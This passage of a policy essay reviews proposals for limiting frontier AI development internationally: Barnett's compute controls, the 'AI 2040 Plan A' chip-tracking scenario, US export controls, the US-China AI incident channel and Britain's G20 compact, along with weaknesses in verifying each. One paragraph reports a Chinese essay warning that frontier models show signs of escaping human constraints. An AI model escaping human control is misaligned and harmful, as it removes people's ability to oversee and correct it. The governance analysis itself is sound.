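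Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because developers routinely make many copies during training and nobody knows how to prove to another country that none survives. Barnett concludes that governments must act before anyone trains such a model. Since they may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it, he wants them to start early by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated and funding research on monitoring. He would also limit how many chips are sold directly to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large cloud companies instead.

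Barnett's definition of a dangerous model complicates this argument because it includes any model that can substantially help develop a catastrophically harmful one, or that someone could modify to do so. He assumes that no existing model qualifies, so his plan would let people keep using them. But Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and METR attributes most of the company's recent acceleration to AI assistance. If this counts as substantial help, one of the developments Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse may already have happened. Otherwise, governments need a way to decide how much help is too much, which he says nobody can yet measure.

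He also suggests that leaders worried enough to restrain their own companies would probably be willing to enforce the limit abroad. But a government might accept an economic loss at home and still refuse to attack a nuclear-armed country. He calls the downsides of his early measures relatively small but doesn't estimate them. One downside is that moving small buyers to the cloud would give more power to a few large companies, some of which build frontier models. Tracking chips is easier to defend than the rest of the programme, because it restricts little by itself and would help to enforce almost any later limit.

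### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes how the United States and China could pace AI development together. In its scenario, decisive action by the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls the scenario Plan A because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction.

According to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two countries would track 98.5% of AI chips through audited data centres called "whitesites". AI would still advance rapidly in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s, once models reached the level of human geniuses, the two countries would pause development for alignment research and then deploy millions of genius-level AIs.

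The untracked 1.5% could still be a lot of computing power. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, the untracked share would be equivalent to 300,000. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second each, these could perform 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, ten times the threshold in American state laws, in about 39 days. But a single secret site with that many chips would need about 420 megawatts. Chips scattered among hundreds of owners would be much less dangerous, unless distributed training let the owners combine them.

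Plan A depends on a tight schedule. Its verification technology would take one to two years to develop, and the project assumes that untrackable computing power will become feasible after about ten years. If AI can fully automate AI research in 2027, as some members of the project expect, the two governments would have to start with simple inspections and crude limits while engineers finished the verification technology.

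In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman rejects the claim that the system would be "trustless". Each country would still have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring hardware and the people who settle disputes. It would also have to trust the other country not to use inspections for spying. Friedman adds that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot give a state a reason to stay in the agreement when its leaders or relative power change. That is true of every arms control treaty, but monitoring can still make it safer to stay, because a state that expects early warning of cheating has less need to cheat first.

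### The American lead and export controls

The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the best American models. The gap between the models that companies keep to themselves is harder to judge, and the six-month estimate by Scher and colleagues is already a year old.

Part of China's progress may depend on American models. In September 2026 three US security agencies said that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai had extracted capabilities from leading American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and China rejected the claims (Associated Press, 2026). If the agencies are right, an American slowdown would also slow those Chinese companies somewhat.

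The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and tightened the rules just before the two presidents met in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Export controls can preserve the American lead and so give the United States more time to slow down. But they also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which would leave more factories to monitor, and they encourage smuggling, which takes chips off the official records. A company that bought smuggled chips would be unlikely to declare them to American inspectors without an amnesty.

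### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the United States had proposed the alert system days earlier and kept chip export controls out of the talks.

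US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Neither country has promised to slow down. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements leave out who will staff the channel and what will happen after an alert.

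Earlier hotlines are a discouraging precedent. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that calls went unanswered after American forces bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. One existing military line requires 48 hours' notice for a call, which would be far too slow for a spreading cyberattack.

Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends regular meetings with a narrow agenda, modelled on the two countries' talks about military safety at sea. Officials who already know one another may be more likely to answer each other in a crisis. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that no single American institution is clearly in charge of testing models or negotiating about their risks, and that China has a similar problem.

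MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would keep the dialogue to a modest exchange of technical practices and avoid anything like an arms control deal. That would make agreement easier but leave out the inspections that a lasting limit depends on. Barnett suggests that the two countries could start by telling each other where their major AI data centres are. This list would be easy to check by satellite and would later give inspectors a place to start.

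Chinese leaders have expressed concern about losing control of AI. Xi said in Washington that the technology must develop under human control, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). In November an essay from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials also worry that the United States may not regulate its most advanced models enough. These statements suggest that the two countries might share a reason to cooperate, but the statements do not show that China would admit foreign inspectors.

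Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance. At the same gathering, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

### Britain's proposed G20 compact

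Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
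- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of the guardrails limits how capable AI may become or how fast it may advance, and none gives one country the right to inspect another. The compact could still help with verification if it led countries to adopt common rules for reporting incidents and testing models. The UK AI Security Institute plans to publish draft standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026.

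Burnham has to persuade governments that recently endorsed a different approach. On 2 September all G20 members adopted the non-binding Carolina Principles, an American proposal that favours separate rules for each sector and no new AI regulators (The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026)). Britain will seek an international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)), so it will be asking other countries to accept safeguards that it has not yet put into its own law. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs both the United States and China.

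### Secret projects, military incentives and surveillance

Sceptics worry that a secret project could find a method that needs very little computing power. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a reader raises the possibility of a brain-like design. The paper responds that such sudden improvements seem rare, but would be a greater worry if Plan A led people to search much harder for them. Even a rare discovery becomes more likely over a long agreement, though. If the chance were 2% a year, it would reach about 18% over ten years.

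Military competition gives states a strong reason to cheat and a good excuse for keeping inspectors out of some sites. Barnett cites Cold War arms inspections as a precedent, and suggests that inspectors could also look for chips at a military base without going inside, by checking satellite images, power supplies and sales records. These methods might reveal a large training cluster but could easily miss a small one.

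Limits on how armed forces use AI would be much harder to verify than limits on training. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). But an inspector who examined a drone could not be sure that its owner wouldn't change the software afterwards. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, finds workable ways to verify some AI agreements but predicts that detailed rules for AI in weapons would face severe political obstacles.

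Another objection is that governments would have to spy on everyone who owns a computer. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that Plan A mainly regulates specialised chips that cost about $40,000 each, not phones or laptops, and that combining many smaller chips works poorly. This is a good answer as long as dangerous models need large clusters. But if training methods kept improving, governments would have to monitor cheaper hardware and restrict more research, so the objection would grow stronger the longer the limit lasted.
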